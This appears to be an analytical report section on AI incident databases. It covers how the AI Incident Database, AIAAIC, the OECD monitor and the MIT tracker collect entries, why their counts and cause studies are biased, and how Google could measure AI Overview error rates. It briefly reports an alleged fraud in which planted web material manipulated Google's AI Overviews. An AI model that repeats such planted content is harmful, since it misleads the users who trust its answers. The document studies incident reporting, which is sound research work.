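Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database to stop companies repeating one another's mistakes, as airlines record accidents to avoid repeating them. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also covers controversies. The OECD runs a third database, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to entries from the AI Incident Database.

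| Collection | Where entries come from | What they mainly record |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, which editors review | Alleged harm or near harm, with links to news reports |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions, which editors review | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| OECD monitor | News articles, which language models classify | Harm, severity, people affected and place |
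| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Broad cause, type of risk and severity |

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, but nobody has to, and neither database offers an incentive. In May 2024 they held 657 and 905 entries, respectively (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). Most of the material comes from news and trade media (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025), so a failure that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear.

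The OECD's automatic method collects more widely, but its filters also let through items that are not single incidents, such as articles about a general pattern. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives several examples. The monitor's entry on the health overviews, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), shows another weakness. Its AI-written summary reports experts' warnings that the errors could harm patients but mentions no patient who was harmed. The AI-written reason for classifying it as an incident nevertheless describes the harm as "realized and ongoing".

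The same entry has fields for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but none for what Google tested before release. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares what the four collections record, and does not list pre-release testing among the main fields for any of them. A linked news article may mention a test, but nobody appears to have counted how often these articles do.

The number of entries is growing quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites counts from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates. The rise could reflect more failures, wider use of AI or more press coverage. NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, warns that its reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend, and the same caution applies to counts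 of AI incidents. If one AI Overview in 1,000 were wrong, Google would produce about 68 wrong answers a second and pass the AI Index's 2025 total in just over five seconds.

### Studies of what caused the incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers read them and sorted their causes into 14 types. Most incidents involved how people used a system, often maliciously, and most harmed someone other than the user. The incidents include fake images, audio and video, so 499 is not a count of language model failures. None of the studies discussed here gives the share of recent entries that concern language models.

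*RealHarm* (2025), which covers only applications built on language models, found that the models' own limitations were a bigger problem than attacks or faulty implementation, and that misinformation was among the most common hazards. This differs from the first collection's result, but the two are compatible because the first collection includes incidents such as a criminal's fake video, which *RealHarm* excludes. The leading "cause" therefore depends heavily on which incidents researchers collect.

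Neither set of causes explains why testing missed a fault. The term "hallucination" applies to a false answer whether the developer never tested the question, tested it once and got a good answer, or saw the error and released the model anyway.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) matched all 874 incidents listed in the AI Incident Database in January 2025 to types of failure that developers had raised in interviews and surveys. A developer may worry about a failure without testing for it, so this comparison doesn't measure test coverage. The Agent Incident Registry could help more, because it records how each agent failed and lets researchers check which kinds of incident a benchmark represents. Even then, a gap in a public benchmark would not prove that a developer's private tests had the same gap.

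*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) labels 50 failures in more detail, but 14 of them are composites its researchers constructed. Its public sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, which was accounting software, not a language model. The set may be useful for testing a classification scheme, but not for estimating how common each cause is.

No published study appears to give the share of incidents that came from untested inputs. Public incident reports could not support such a figure, because finding an incident's precise cause often requires information that only the developer has (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents, which may give regulators better evidence, though not about minor faults.

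### Which failures get reported

The press is more likely to report strange and severe failures than dull ones. Suppose a product makes 10 million dull errors and 10,000 bizarre ones. If one in a million dull errors and one in 200 bizarre errors reach a database, it will contain 10 dull errors and 50 bizarre ones. The bizarre errors are 0.1% of all failures but 83% of the entries. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so researchers can't calculate the true shares from the entries.

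Two recent cases show what kind of failure attracts attention. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* an FBI allegation that a man used manipulated overviews to pose as a professional American football player, in a scheme that took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false answers in AI Overviews. A false answer about a shop's opening hours is unlikely to lead to an FBI investigation or a court case, however many people see it.

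A severe incident can begin with an ordinary input. Looking up a person's name is one of the most common uses of a search engine. In the fraud case, the unusual part was the material that someone had allegedly planted for Google to find. Because the story is odd, readers may wrongly conclude that the search was odd too.

The databases also over-represent sudden events. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues note that harm which builds up over months, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, rarely has a single event to report. The number of failures behind each entry also varies widely. The OECD has a single entry for the health overviews, however many people read them.

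Companies have reasons to call a failure rare: doing so makes the product seem safe for most people and suggests that no reasonable test would have caught the fault. Critics have interests too. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used to detect unsupported claims, and news publishers lose visitors when Google answers a question itself. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to ask how many searches each claim is based on.

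Google could provide much better evidence by taking a random sample of searches that produced an overview, having people check the answers, and publishing separate error rates for common, rare and new queries. It would need to sample extra rare queries to measure their error rate well, then weight the results by how often people make each kind of search.
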